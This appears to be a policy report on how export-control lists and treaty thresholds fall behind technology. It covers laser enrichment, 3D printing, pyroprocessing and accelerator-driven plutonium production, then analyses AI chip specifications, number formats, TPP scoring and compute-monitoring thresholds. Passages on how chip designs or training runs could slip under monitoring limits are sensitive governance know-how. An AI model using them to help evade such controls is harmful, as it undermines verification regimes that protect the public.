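Laser enrichment separates isotopes by using precisely tuned light to excite only the atoms or molecules that contain one of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has now licensed the first commercial plant, in Paducah, Kentucky, for up to 6 million SWU a year, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). But its developer, Global Laser Enrichment, has not made a final investment decision, and all commercial enrichment still uses centrifuges. The company aimed to start by 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *GLE submits full application for laser enrichment facility licence*. NRC records show that the company received a licence for another site in 2012 but gave it up in 2021.

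The lists covered laser enrichment decades early. Annex II has a section on laser enrichment equipment, and Annex I, the companion list of activities that states must report, includes the manufacture of laser-based systems. But neither entry helps much if nobody can find the plant, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* raised the concern that a laser plant might be harder to detect than a centrifuge plant because it is smaller and uses less energy.

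Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, changes how a factory makes a part but not what the part is for. A printed end cap falls under the same list entry as a machined one if it has the same dimensions and strength. But instead of importing the listed part, a state could import a printer, metal powder and a design file, then make the part at home. Annex II covers equipment and material, so nobody would have to report the file. This gap existed before 3D printing, as Khan showed by taking blueprints. Rotating parts need extreme precision, which probably limits printing to simpler components for now.

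The entries in Annex II fit pyroprocessing least well, and the electrorefiners it uses are missing from the list. Pyroprocessing separates spent fuel in molten salt, without the nitric acid or solvent used in Purex, so the annex's tests for acid resistance cannot identify its equipment. To cover it, experts would have to describe a different kind of plant, not just change the numbers in the existing entries.

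Particle accelerators could create a similar gap, because Annex I does not list accelerator-driven systems among the activities that states must report. These systems use a particle beam to supply neutrons to a reactor core that cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, and those neutrons can turn uranium into plutonium. Mayhew cited a 1998 estimate of 2 kilograms of plutonium a year for one configuration and a 2013 estimate of 3 to 4 kilograms. At those rates, a state would need two to four years to make the IAEA's 8 kilograms. A bomb would still need the same amount of plutonium, but inspectors relying on the annex could miss where it was made.

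## How fast do AI chips, their memory and their packaging change?

From 2020 to 2026, the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's leading accelerator grew by about 53 percent a year, roughly four times the annual growth rate of centrifuge output between 1960 and 2005. Memory, packaging and the links between chips have changed at different rates, and some specifications have fallen from one model to the next. Within a few years, a control list entry that measures only one specification no longer reflects the others.

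### Leading accelerators since 2020

The speeds below are "dense" speeds, which count only operations the chip performs, in petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations per second). Makers often advertise speeds twice as high, which assume that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. The last column gives the number of accelerators that exchange data fast enough to work much like one large processor.

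The Rubin figures come from Nvidia's page for its current rack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps* and SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* cover the models from the H100 to the B300. The A100 row and most AMD, Google and Huawei rows follow the companies' published specifications.

| Accelerator | First shipped | 16-bit speed (petaflops) | Memory | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Compute dies per package | Tightly linked group |
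|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 0.31 | 80 GB HBM2E | 2.0 | 1 | 8 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 0.99 | 80 GB HBM3 | 3.35 | 1 | 8 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 0.99 | 141 GB HBM3E | 4.8 | 1 | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2.5 | 180–192 GB HBM3E | 8 | 2 | 72 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2.5 | 288 GB HBM3E | 8 | 2 | 72 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 4.0 | 288 GB HBM4 | 19.2 | 2 | 72 |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 1.3 | 192 GB HBM3 | 5.3 | 8 | 8 |
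| Google Ironwood | 2025 | 2.3 | 192 GB HBM3E | 7.4 | 2 | 9,216 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | About 0.8 | 128 GB | Just over half the B200's | 2 | 384 |

Nvidia's group of 72 chips fits in one rack, while Google's and Huawei's groups fill many racks. The Huawei bandwidth figure comes from a comparison by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reported in August 2026 that Rubin shipments were beginning.

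A control list has to account for changes between quarters as well as between chip generations. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU accelerators, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined computing capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 per chip. Units rose by about 65 percent from the previous quarter while capacity doubled. The average chip therefore became about a fifth more powerful in three months, because a larger share of shipments were stronger models.

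### Growth rates

The next table turns Nvidia's rows into average yearly growth.

| Property | A100 to Rubin, 2020–26 | H100 to Rubin, 2022–26 | Independent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 53% | 42% | 60–62% |
| Memory size | 24% | 38% | 23% |
| Memory bandwidth | 45% | 55% | 23% |
| Compute dies per package | 12% | 19% | None |
| Tightly linked group | 44% | 73% | None |

The main independent estimate is *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), which found that dense FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years and that memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.29 to 3.41 years. An Epoch AI figure from April 2025, reproduced by the investment firm BOND in *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), shows almost the same growth in speed, at 1.6 times a year per chip. Epoch AI's older *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found slower growth across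 47 accelerators, with speed doubling every 2.3 years (35 percent a year) and memory every four years (19 percent a year). Someone drafting a control list from the 2023 estimate would expect speed to rise about 2.5-fold in three years, compared with more than fourfold under the 2026 estimate.

Growth rates calculated from two endpoints are rough. For example, starting from the first A100, which had 40 gigabytes of memory, would raise memory growth since 2020 from 24 to 39 percent a year. The last two rows of the table show sudden jumps rather than steady growth. Nvidia's standard linked group stayed at eight accelerators for years and then grew to 72 in a single generation.

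Even so, the gap between the table and the long-run estimate for bandwidth is too large to be explained by the choice of endpoints. Since 2022 Nvidia has raised bandwidth more than twice as fast as the 2026 study found, and faster than 16-bit speed. The study probably averages over a longer period, in which arithmetic speed grew much faster than memory bandwidth. More recently, companies have wanted chips for running models as well as training them, and running a large model depends heavily on how fast the chip can read its memory.

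Epoch AI found a similar gap across the whole market. In November 2026 it reported that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. The first figure uses a new index that includes memory and communication between chips. Both figures are totals, so much of the growth comes from selling more chips, but the gap between them has to come from how the chips are built. A control list based on arithmetic alone would have missed a large part of that year's increase in what the hardware could do.

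### How the properties drift apart

Nvidia made the H200 by attaching more and faster memory to the H100's processor die. The two chips do arithmetic at the same speed, so any entry that measures only speed, including TPP, scores them the same. But Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that the H200 generates text up to 1.9 times as fast with one 70-billion-parameter model. Memory size also determines which models fit. Wing VC calculates that a 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model needs about 1,053 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. That fits on eight H200s, which have 1,128 gigabytes in total, but not on eight H100s, which have 640.

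The B300 gained speed in one kind of arithmetic by giving up speed in others. According to Tom's Hardware, its 4-bit speed is 50% higher than the B200's and its 16-bit speed is the same. Its speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for physical simulations, fell from 40 trillion operations per second to 1.3 trillion. A list with a limit of 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second would have covered the H100 and the B200, missed the B300, and covered Rubin, which Nvidia rates at 33 trillion. No revision schedule would have helped with that gap, because it arose when the designers gave 64-bit speed less priority in one chip and then restored it, not because the limit was too high or too low.

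Memory size can mislead in the same way. The B300 and Rubin both have 288 gigabytes of memory, but Rubin reads it 2.4 times as fast.

Computing performance has grown much faster for complete systems than for single chips. An eight-chip H100 server delivers about 7.9 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic and a Rubin rack delivers 288, a 36-fold increase in four years, or about 146 percent a year. A control-list entry for complete systems, such as "a server with more than 50 petaflops", would have covered nothing in Nvidia's standard range in one generation and its main product in the next.

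### From HBM3 to HBM4

A stack of high-bandwidth memory is a pile of thin memory dies on top of a base die, with vertical wires running through it. Each generation has made the stack faster, but by different means. The bandwidth of a package follows from three numbers:

bandwidth in bytes per second = stacks × data connections per stack × bits per second per connection ÷ 8

| Accelerator | Memory type | Stacks | Connections per stack | Billion bits per second per connection | Result (terabytes per second) |
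|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | HBM3 | 5 | 1,024 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| B200 | HBM3E | 8 | 1,024 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Rubin | HBM4 | 8 | 2,048 | 9.4 | 19.2 |

HBM3E kept the layout of HBM3 but ran each connection faster, while HBM4 doubled the number of connections. A control-list entry that named "HBM3" would have needed rewording for each generation, and a limit on the speed of each connection would have missed most of the gain from HBM4. A limit on the bandwidth of a whole stack would have kept working, because stack bandwidth rose from about 0.7 to 1.0 to 2.4 terabytes per second across the three chips.

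The stated bandwidth of a single chip can also change. In March 2025 Nvidia planned 13 terabytes per second for Rubin, and by January 2026 it was promising 22. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, Nvidia wanted to catch up with AMD's coming MI450 and had asked memory makers for speeds well above the industry standard for HBM4. The firm expected the first shipments to reach only about 20. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reports that Nvidia quietly edited the specification at the end of October. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, a Hungarian report, gives the new figure as 19.2, with the computing speed unchanged.

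The same report shows that a GPU's memory bandwidth can depend on the product it is sold in. Nvidia also sells Rubin in an eight-GPU server, whose total bandwidth fell from 176 to 130 terabytes per second. That is about 16 per GPU, about 15 percent less than in the rack. If a treaty set its limit at 18, the list would cover the GPU in the rack but not in the server. Rotor tubes do not raise this problem, because an inspector can measure a tube's diameter, which is the same wherever the tube is installed. For memory bandwidth, a list would have to specify whether the maker's rating or a test result counts, and in which product.

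### What counts as one chip

The machines that print chips can expose only about 850 square millimetres of silicon at a time. The H100 was already close to that limit, so Nvidia built the B200 by joining two dies of nearly the maximum size in one package. A fast connection between them lets software treat the pair as a single processor.

Packaging matters a great deal for an entry that counts dies. Rubin's 16-bit speed is four times the H100's, but Rubin has two compute dies, each only twice as fast as the H100's single die. One of the two doublings therefore came from packaging. If officials had set a limit of 1.5 petaflops per die in 2022, they would have expected it to cover the next generation, but the B200, at 1.25 petaflops per die, would have fallen below it, and so would the B300. AMD's MI300X has eight small compute dies, each slower than 0.2 petaflops.

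Counting chips is no easier than measuring them, because the definition of a chip varies. Nvidia said in 2025 that it would start calling each die a "GPU", which would have made its 72-package rack the "NVL144" without adding any hardware. Its current page calls the rack "NVL72" again. The page also lists 12 "chips" for one Rubin GPU, which is consistent with two compute dies, two smaller dies for connections and eight memory stacks. If each stack holds twelve memory dies and a base die, the package contains 108 separate pieces of silicon. A rule limiting a site to 100 chips could therefore allow 100 Rubin GPUs if each package counts as one chip, eight if each counts as 12, or none if every piece of silicon counts.

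The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by counting H100-equivalents. A limit of 16 chips, rather than 16 H100-equivalents, would have allowed sixteen Rubin GPUs, which together have the 16-bit speed of about 65 H100s. The US method of calculating performance at the highest level of integration also works well here, because the result is the same however the maker divides the silicon. It works less well for very large systems. ServeTheHome's coverage of the Hot Chips conference in 2026 shows Nvidia giving Rubin's headline figures for a 100-megawatt data centre rather than a chip or a rack. If makers increasingly design at that scale, someone will have to define and defend where "the highest level of integration" stops.

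Splitting a processor into specialised dies creates a smaller problem. In Rubin, the circuits that link one GPU to others are on separate dies from the circuits that do the arithmetic. A control list entry that defined a controlled die by both its arithmetic and its external links would therefore match none of the dies in the package.

Stacking dies vertically will complicate control-list entries that use area. AMD's MI300X already places its compute dies on top of larger base dies, and Nvidia plans 3D stacking for 2028. If two logic dies of 400 square millimetres, each with a TPP of 1,200, were stacked, dividing their combined TPP of 2,400 by their total area would give a performance density of 3. Dividing by the package's footprint instead would give 6, just over the US limit of 5.92. The US rule uses the total area of the dies, so stacking alone would not push a product over the limit.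 But a designer could lower the density to stay under the limit by adding a die with many memory cells and little arithmetic, made with modern transistors so that its area counts.

### The roadmap to 2028

Nvidia updates its data-centre range every year and publishes its plans about two years ahead. Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, suggests that officials should not rely on this notice to prepare. The 2025 plan was for a package twice as fast as Rubin, with four compute dies and a terabyte of memory in 16 stacks. A new rack called Kyber would hold 144 of these packages. Chief executive Jensen Huang was still presenting the terabyte version on stage in March 2026, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'*.

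Much of that plan then came into doubt:

- Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, relayed a report in June that Nvidia had dropped the four-die package because it would be hard to manufacture.
- James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, cited SemiAnalysis, which blamed problems with a large circuit board inside the rack.
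- Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* described test designs with as little as 192 gigabytes and the older HBM4.
- Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, reported in September that the stacks would have eight layers of memory instead of twelve.

Nvidia has not confirmed these press and analyst reports. In July Huang said that the roadmap was intact, but he did not address the rumoured Kyber delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

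If the reports are right, an official who set a 2027 memory limit from the published roadmap could have been wrong by a factor of five. The leading chip of 2027 might have less memory than the B300 of 2025. An entry covering chips with at least 256 gigabytes would then include the older chip but not the newer one. The reported switch from one package of four dies to pairs of two-die packages would also halve each package's score without changing the amount of silicon on the board.

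Nvidia's Feynman, the generation after Rubin, is due in 2028 with stacked dies and "custom HBM". Nvidia has not explained the term, but it probably means a base die made to order, which could do some of the processor's work. US rules list memory and processors separately, and a memory stack that also computes would not fit neatly into either category.

### Accelerators without high-bandwidth memory

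All the chips in the first table use HBM, but some AI accelerators do not, including one that Nvidia now sells alongside Rubin. HBM is therefore an imperfect way to identify serious AI chips, even though it is expensive, three companies make nearly all of it, and ordinary computers do not contain it.

The Groq 3 LPU keeps its data in SRAM, a fast kind of memory built into the processor die itself. Wccftech lists 500 megabytes of it, with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, almost eight times Rubin's. This capacity is small for large models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 2,000 such chips, while four Rubin GPUs could hold it. Operators accept this because the chips produce text very quickly once the model is spread across them. Nvidia projects that racks of these chips, working with a Rubin rack, could deliver up to 35 times as much output per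 megawatt on the largest models.

An entry would not cover the Groq chip if it required HBM, a minimum memory size, or a minimum bandwidth to memory outside the processor, which is close to zero for this chip. An entry based on TPP would cover it. The chip's 8-bit speed of 1.2 petaflops gives a TPP of 9,600, about 0.6 times that of an H100 and twice the higher US limit of 2023.

The American company Cerebras also does without HBM. It makes one processor, about the size of a dinner plate, from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of SRAM. A list that counted dies would count this processor as one die. Other makers are combining SRAM with HBM. Google's TPU 8i has three times as much SRAM as its predecessor, according to Pinggy, a software company. The amount of HBM on a chip may therefore become a poorer guide to what the chip can do, even when it still has some.

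Ordinary graphics memory is the other substitute, and it works because a language model answers a question in two stages, only the second of which badly needs HBM. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. It then writes the answer one piece at a time and has to read much of the model from memory for each piece. In September 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a chip for the first stage that has 128 gigabytes of graphics memory. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, which went on sale that year, has 96 gigabytes and a bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second, a little over half the H100's.

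The table below compares some possible entries. All the limits are illustrative except the last, which is the higher US limit of 2023.

| Possible entry | Products it would miss |
|---|---|
| At least 80 GB of HBM | Groq 3 LPU, Cerebras wafer, RTX PRO 6000, Rubin CPX |
| At least 3 terabytes per second to memory outside the processor | Groq 3 LPU, Cerebras wafer, RTX PRO 6000 |
| At least 1.5 petaflops of 16-bit speed per die | B200, B300, MI300X |
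| At least 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second | B300, Groq 3 LPU |
| TPP of at least 4,800 | None of these, but it scores the H100 and H200 alike |

TPP works best because it depends on neither the type of memory nor the number of dies. Adding a memory limit would distinguish the H200 from the H100, provided that exceeding either limit were enough for a chip to be controlled. If a chip had to exceed both, the entry would not cover any design without HBM.

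Widening the memory limit to cover graphics memory would also bring in consumer goods. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, has the same memory bandwidth as the professional RTX PRO 6000, so any bandwidth limit that covered one would cover the other. Officials would have to separate them by memory size, which would work only until game players wanted more than the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes.

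## What do new number formats do to a performance threshold?

Nvidia's Rubin is equivalent to about 4, 9 or 13 H100s by total processing performance (TPP), depending on the number format used to measure speed and whether operations skipped because they involve zeros are counted. TPP multiplies speed by bit length so that the format should not matter, and it hardly did up to the B200 of 2024. Since then, Nvidia has increased 8-bit and 4-bit speed faster than 16-bit speed, so its newer chips' scores vary more by format.

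### From 32 bits to four

A floating-point number has one sign bit, some exponent bits that set its range, and some fraction bits that set its precision.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | First Nvidia data-centre chip with fast matrix circuits for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | None |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | V100 (2017) |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | A100 (2020) |
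| FP8 (E4M3 version) | 4 | 3 | 448 | H100 (2022) |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | B200 (2024) |

Shorter numbers use less energy and circuit space. *L03 Memory+Metrics+Einsums+Transformers*, a set of lecture slides by Sze and Emer, lists 3.7 picojoules for a 32-bit floating-point multiplication and 1.1 for a 16-bit one, so halving the length cut the energy by about 70 percent. Reading a 32-bit number from main memory took 640 picojoules, so moving shorter numbers saves even more.

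Researchers originally trained neural networks in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32). Training involves repeatedly measuring a model's error and making tiny corrections to its weights (the numbers that define the model). The 16-bit format FP16 rounds the smallest corrections to zero. One remedy is to multiply the error by a large constant before computing the corrections, then divide the corrections by the same constant. Another is to use BF16, a 16-bit format with the range of FP32 but less precision. Either way, the training program keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights so that small corrections can add up.

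The network also stays accurate because each of its outputs is a sum of many products. Rounding errors partly cancel in the sum, and the chip adds the products in a format with more bits. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its 2024 model V3 largely in FP8.

FP4 is much harder to use, since apart from the sign it can express only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Block scaling makes it practical. In Nvidia's version, NVFP4, it works roughly like this:

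1. Software divides the numbers into groups of 16.
2. It finds the largest number in each group and divides it by 6 to get a scale for that group.
3. It divides every number in the group by the scale and rounds to the nearest FP4 value.
4. The chip multiplies the short numbers and applies the scales to the results.

If the largest number in a group is 3, the scale is 0.5. A weight of 1.1 divided by that scale is 2.2, which rounds to 2 and represents 1.0. If the same group contained a 96, the scale would be 16 and the 1.1 would round to zero. Each group has only 16 numbers, so one large value can affect at most 15 others. Each group's scale takes 8 bits, so NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per number.

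Engineers can also keep the most sensitive layers of a model in a longer format. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave used NVFP4 in its first published tests of a Rubin rack. Those tests ran an existing model rather than training one. Training in four bits is newer and more delicate, though Nvidia now gives a separate speed for it.

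### One chip with several scores

The legal text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives an example of the correction for bit length. A chip reaches the TPP limit of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. This assumes halving the length doubles the speed, which was true of Nvidia's leading chips for several generations. The table shows their TPP at each length, excluding any gain from skipping zeros. The A100's 8-bit and 4-bit scores are for integer operations.

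| Accelerator | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 15,824 | About 15,830 | None |
| B200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| B300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

The Rubin row comes from the speeds that Nvidia publishes:

- 4,000 trillion FP16 operations × 16 bits = 64,000, or 4.0 H100-equivalents
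- 17,500 trillion FP8 operations × 8 bits = 140,000, or 8.8 H100-equivalents
- 35,000 trillion FP4 "training" operations × 4 bits = 140,000, or 8.8 again
- 50,000 trillion FP4 "inference" operations × 4 bits = 200,000, or 12.6 H100-equivalents

Rubin's 8-bit and 4-bit scores are more than twice its 16-bit score because Nvidia doubled the width of the matrix circuits for FP8 and FP4 but not for BF16, as Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) reported in *Vera Rubin*. Rubin is therefore 3.5 times as fast as the B200 in the two shorter formats and 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. They took the design as a sign that Nvidia expects most AI work to move to the shorter formats.

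US exporters must use the highest score, so this shift doesn't keep Rubin off the US list. A lab that still trains in BF16 gets four H100s' worth of arithmetic from a Rubin chip, and one that trains in FP8 gets almost nine.

A more awkward failure is that TPP gives less weight to operations in shorter formats. It counts an FP4 operation as a quarter of an FP16 operation, even though the two may do nearly the same job with good block scaling. A January 2026 rule made chips eligible for case-by-case review for China if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* gives the H200 as an example of an eligible chip. A chip with half the speed and bandwidth of a B200 would also meet both limits, with a TPP of 20,000 and 4,000 gigabytes per second. Its TPP would be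 only 26 percent higher than the H200's, but it could do 5,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, about 2.5 times the H200's best speed in any format.

### Does the 50-petaflop figure count?

The US rule counts only a chip's dense speed, which excludes gains from skipping zeros (sparsity). The chipmaker Qualcomm (2025) explains that dense speed reflects how many multiply-accumulate units a processor has.

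Rubin's published design makes it possible to check which figure is dense. By Chu and colleagues' account, the chip has 224 processing blocks, each able to do 32,768 FP4 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, and runs at 2.38 billion cycles per second:

224 × 32,768 × 2.38 billion × 2 = 34.9 thousand trillion operations per second

That matches Nvidia's training figure of 35 petaflops. Reaching 50 petaflops without skipping any operations would require a clock speed of about 3.4 billion cycles per second, so the 50-petaflop figure cannot come from counting the chip's multipliers.

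Published figures for Rubin's FP4 speed have varied. SemiAnalysis first gave 50 petaflops dense, but its later *Another Giant Leap* gave 50 sparse and 33.3 dense. A copy of Nvidia's specifications on Wccftech has a footnote mark on the training speeds but not on the inference speed. Nvidia's current page labels the 50-petaflop figure a "sparse specification".

That label should settle the matter under the present rule, and 140,000 is the right score. But the reason for excluding sparsity is weaker than it was. Earlier chips doubled their advertised speed only if engineers first set half of a model's weights to zero and retrained it, and hardly anyone did. Rubin can apply sparsity to an ordinary model while it runs. Ibarra and colleagues described a method that keeps two of every four intermediate values and discards the rest. At the Hot Chips conference, Nvidia said most models need no changes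 and showed benchmark results in which sparse runs tracked dense ones, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

If those results hold up in ordinary use, the rule will exclude speed that customers really get. It is too early to know whether they will. CoreWeave's tests do not appear to have used the feature, and Chu and colleagues reported that many engineers doubted it would work well.

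Rubin is on the US list with either the dense or the sparse figure, since both scores are at least about 30 times the limit. The choice of figure matters more for limits on whole installations. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power has a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. If exporters calculate TPP for that rule in the same way, a rack of 72 Rubins has a score of 10,080,000 with the dense figure, which is below the threshold, and 14,400,000 with the sparse figure, which is above it.

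### Sixteen H100-equivalents in the draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any "covered chip cluster". This is a set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, meaning a TPP above 253,184 or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they share work over a network.

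The draft defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FP16 operations per second "or" a TPP of 15,824. These two measures are equivalent for an H100 but not for a Rubin, and the definition does not specify which format to use when a chip's scores differ. The next table gives the smallest number of chips that would cross each threshold.

| Accelerator | 16-bit score | Highest dense score | Memory |
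|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| H200 | 17 | 17 | 10 |
| B200 | 7 | 7 | 7 or 8 |
| B300 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Rubin | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Rubin Ultra, 2025 plan | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Two Rubins exceed the limit at either their dense or sparse 4-bit speed, so the dispute over sparsity does not affect the result. But the number format does, because Nvidia sells a board with two Rubins that would need monitoring if 4-bit speed counts and would not if only 16-bit speed counts.

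A single Rubin Ultra package could have been a covered cluster. Nvidia's 2025 plan was for 100 petaflops of FP4 per package, twice the Rubin figure. If the dense share is the same as Rubin's, the TPP is 280,000, or 17.7 H100-equivalents. Even SemiAnalysis' lower estimate of Rubin's dense speed would give about 267,000. The package would equal only eight H100s by its 16-bit speed, and its terabyte of memory would be under the limit. If Nvidia has switched to packages with two dies, as the press has reported, each package would probably have about the same TPP as a Rubin and be below the threshold.

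How officials read the threshold affects how long a secret training run would take. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and its cluster limit is meant to make such a run infeasibly slow on unmonitored chips. Sixteen H100s would take two years at full 16-bit speed, or one year in FP8. If officials counted only 16-bit speed, a developer could keep three Rubins without monitoring and finish in 110 days using FP4. If they used the highest dense score, the developer could keep only one Rubin without monitoring, and the run would take 11 months. Real training runs are slower, and all these times would double at half of peak speed, which Scher and colleagues assumed when estimating costs.

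For training, the draft counts either the FP16-equivalent number of operations or the total number in the format used, whichever is higher. An FP4 operation therefore counts in full towards the training limit but only as a quarter of an FP16 operation in a chip's TPP. This stricter count would keep a developer from fitting more operations under the training limit by switching to shorter number formats.

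Shorter formats weaken the memory limit too. Memory of 1,280 gigabytes can hold a model with 640 billion weights at 16 bits per weight, or about 2.3 trillion at NVFP4's 4.5 bits. Rubin also supports a format in which each weight is a 3-bit index into a small table of eight values. Each group of 512 weights shares one table, which brings the total to 3.125 bits per weight. The same memory could then hold almost 3.3 trillion weights.

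Ibarra and colleagues calculated that Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, would take up about 1,094 gigabytes in this format. It would fit on nine H200s, which would be under both limits in the draft. However, the H200s would have to unpack the weights in software and would have little memory left for other data. The accuracy of models at three bits will depend on how well engineers choose the tables. The index format doesn't affect TPP, because Rubin converts the weights to FP8 before multiplying them.

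### Measures that look only at long numbers

The older international measure of computer performance, adjusted peak performance, has the opposite problem because it excludes short-number arithmetic, the kind that AI later came to rely on. It counts only 64-bit arithmetic and multiplies the speed by 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for others. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2006 that cheap processors could now do short-number arithmetic for multimedia, and that counting it overstated their value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. Dropping it was sensible when officials were worried about scientific simulation.

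With the 0.3 weighting, the B300's 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second give it a score of 0.39, about half the limit of 0.75 that governments agreed on in 2005 for complete computers. The B200 scores 12, so this measure would rank the B300 far below its predecessor, even though the B300 is the better AI chip.

A 2022 US definition of a supercomputer partly addresses the problem by setting thresholds for two number formats. According to KPMG (2022), a system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet qualifies if it reaches 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic. By Nvidia's figures, it would take 42 Rubin racks to reach the 64-bit threshold and 22 to reach the 32-bit threshold. With B300s, it would take 1,069 racks to reach the 64-bit threshold.

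Even at 64-bit precision, a chip can now have more than one rated speed. Nvidia rates Rubin at 33 trillion ordinary 64-bit operations per second, but at 200 trillion for matrix multiplication that emulates 64-bit precision using shorter formats. If emulation counts, seven racks are enough for either test.

Integer arithmetic has declined similarly. Rubin performs 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, compared with 17,500 trillion 8-bit floating-point operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. An entry that covered chips with at least 600 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second would include the A100 of 2020 but miss Rubin.

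### Counting rules that could last

The table below compares five ways of converting a chip into H100-equivalents.

| Counting rule | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Highest dense TPP | 2.5 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| Operations per second in the fastest dense format | 5.1 | 7.6 | 17.7 |
| 64-bit speed | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Number of transistors | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

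Any rule tied to one format has the same weakness as the 64-bit measure. A chip company could stay under a 16-bit limit by building a chip with few 16-bit circuits, and Rubin shows that the market is already pushing designs in that direction.

Counting every operation equally, whatever its length, removes TPP's discount for short formats but gives them too much weight. Cadence, a company that makes chip-design software, points out that one 16-bit multiply-accumulate is not equivalent to eight 2-bit ones. A chip with a very fast 1-bit or 2-bit mode that no serious model used would get a huge score.

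Transistor counts do not depend on number formats. Under the 2025 US rule, a chip factory can show that a chip is outside the strictest category if the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. But transistor counts are a crude measure of AI capacity. Nvidia's Vera, an ordinary central processor that accompanies Rubin, has 227 billion transistors, more than the B200 AI chip.

Testing chips on a real model would account for formats, sparsity and memory together, but the result depends on how the test is run. In Ibarra and colleagues' comparison, a Rubin rack produced about twice as much text per megawatt as a B300 rack when each user received up to 100 tokens (pieces of text) per second. At 200 tokens per second it produced about four times as much, and at 300 more than five times. Software also changes the result. Nvidia claimed a tenfold gain by comparing Rubin with an older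 rack running 2025 software, and that rack has since become faster.

The highest dense TPP is probably the best single rule. It counts whichever format designers favour, so a chip's score does not drop sharply when they cut back another. Its main weakness is that it discounts short formats, but a second limit could reduce that problem. An entry might cover any chip that exceeds a TPP limit or does more than 2,500 trillion operations per second in a format that developers use for AI. That would cover the half-sized B200 and leave out the H200. Officials would have to maintain a list of qualifying formats, and Nvidia has introduced a new format every two or three years since 2017.

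## What happened to earlier limits on computer exports?

The US government raised its export limit for powerful computers almost a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002. Officials could raise the number every few months, but it took them and their partners until 2005 to replace the formula behind it, five years after experts told government auditors that the formula was invalid. This is the longest record of officials trying to keep a threshold in step with computing.

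The old formula gave a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The United States first coordinated its limits with other governments through CoCom, the committee that kept Western technology from the Soviet bloc until 1994, and through a 1984 agreement with Japan, the other major maker of supercomputers. Since 1996 it has used the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of governments that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods.

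### The limits from 1992 to 2002
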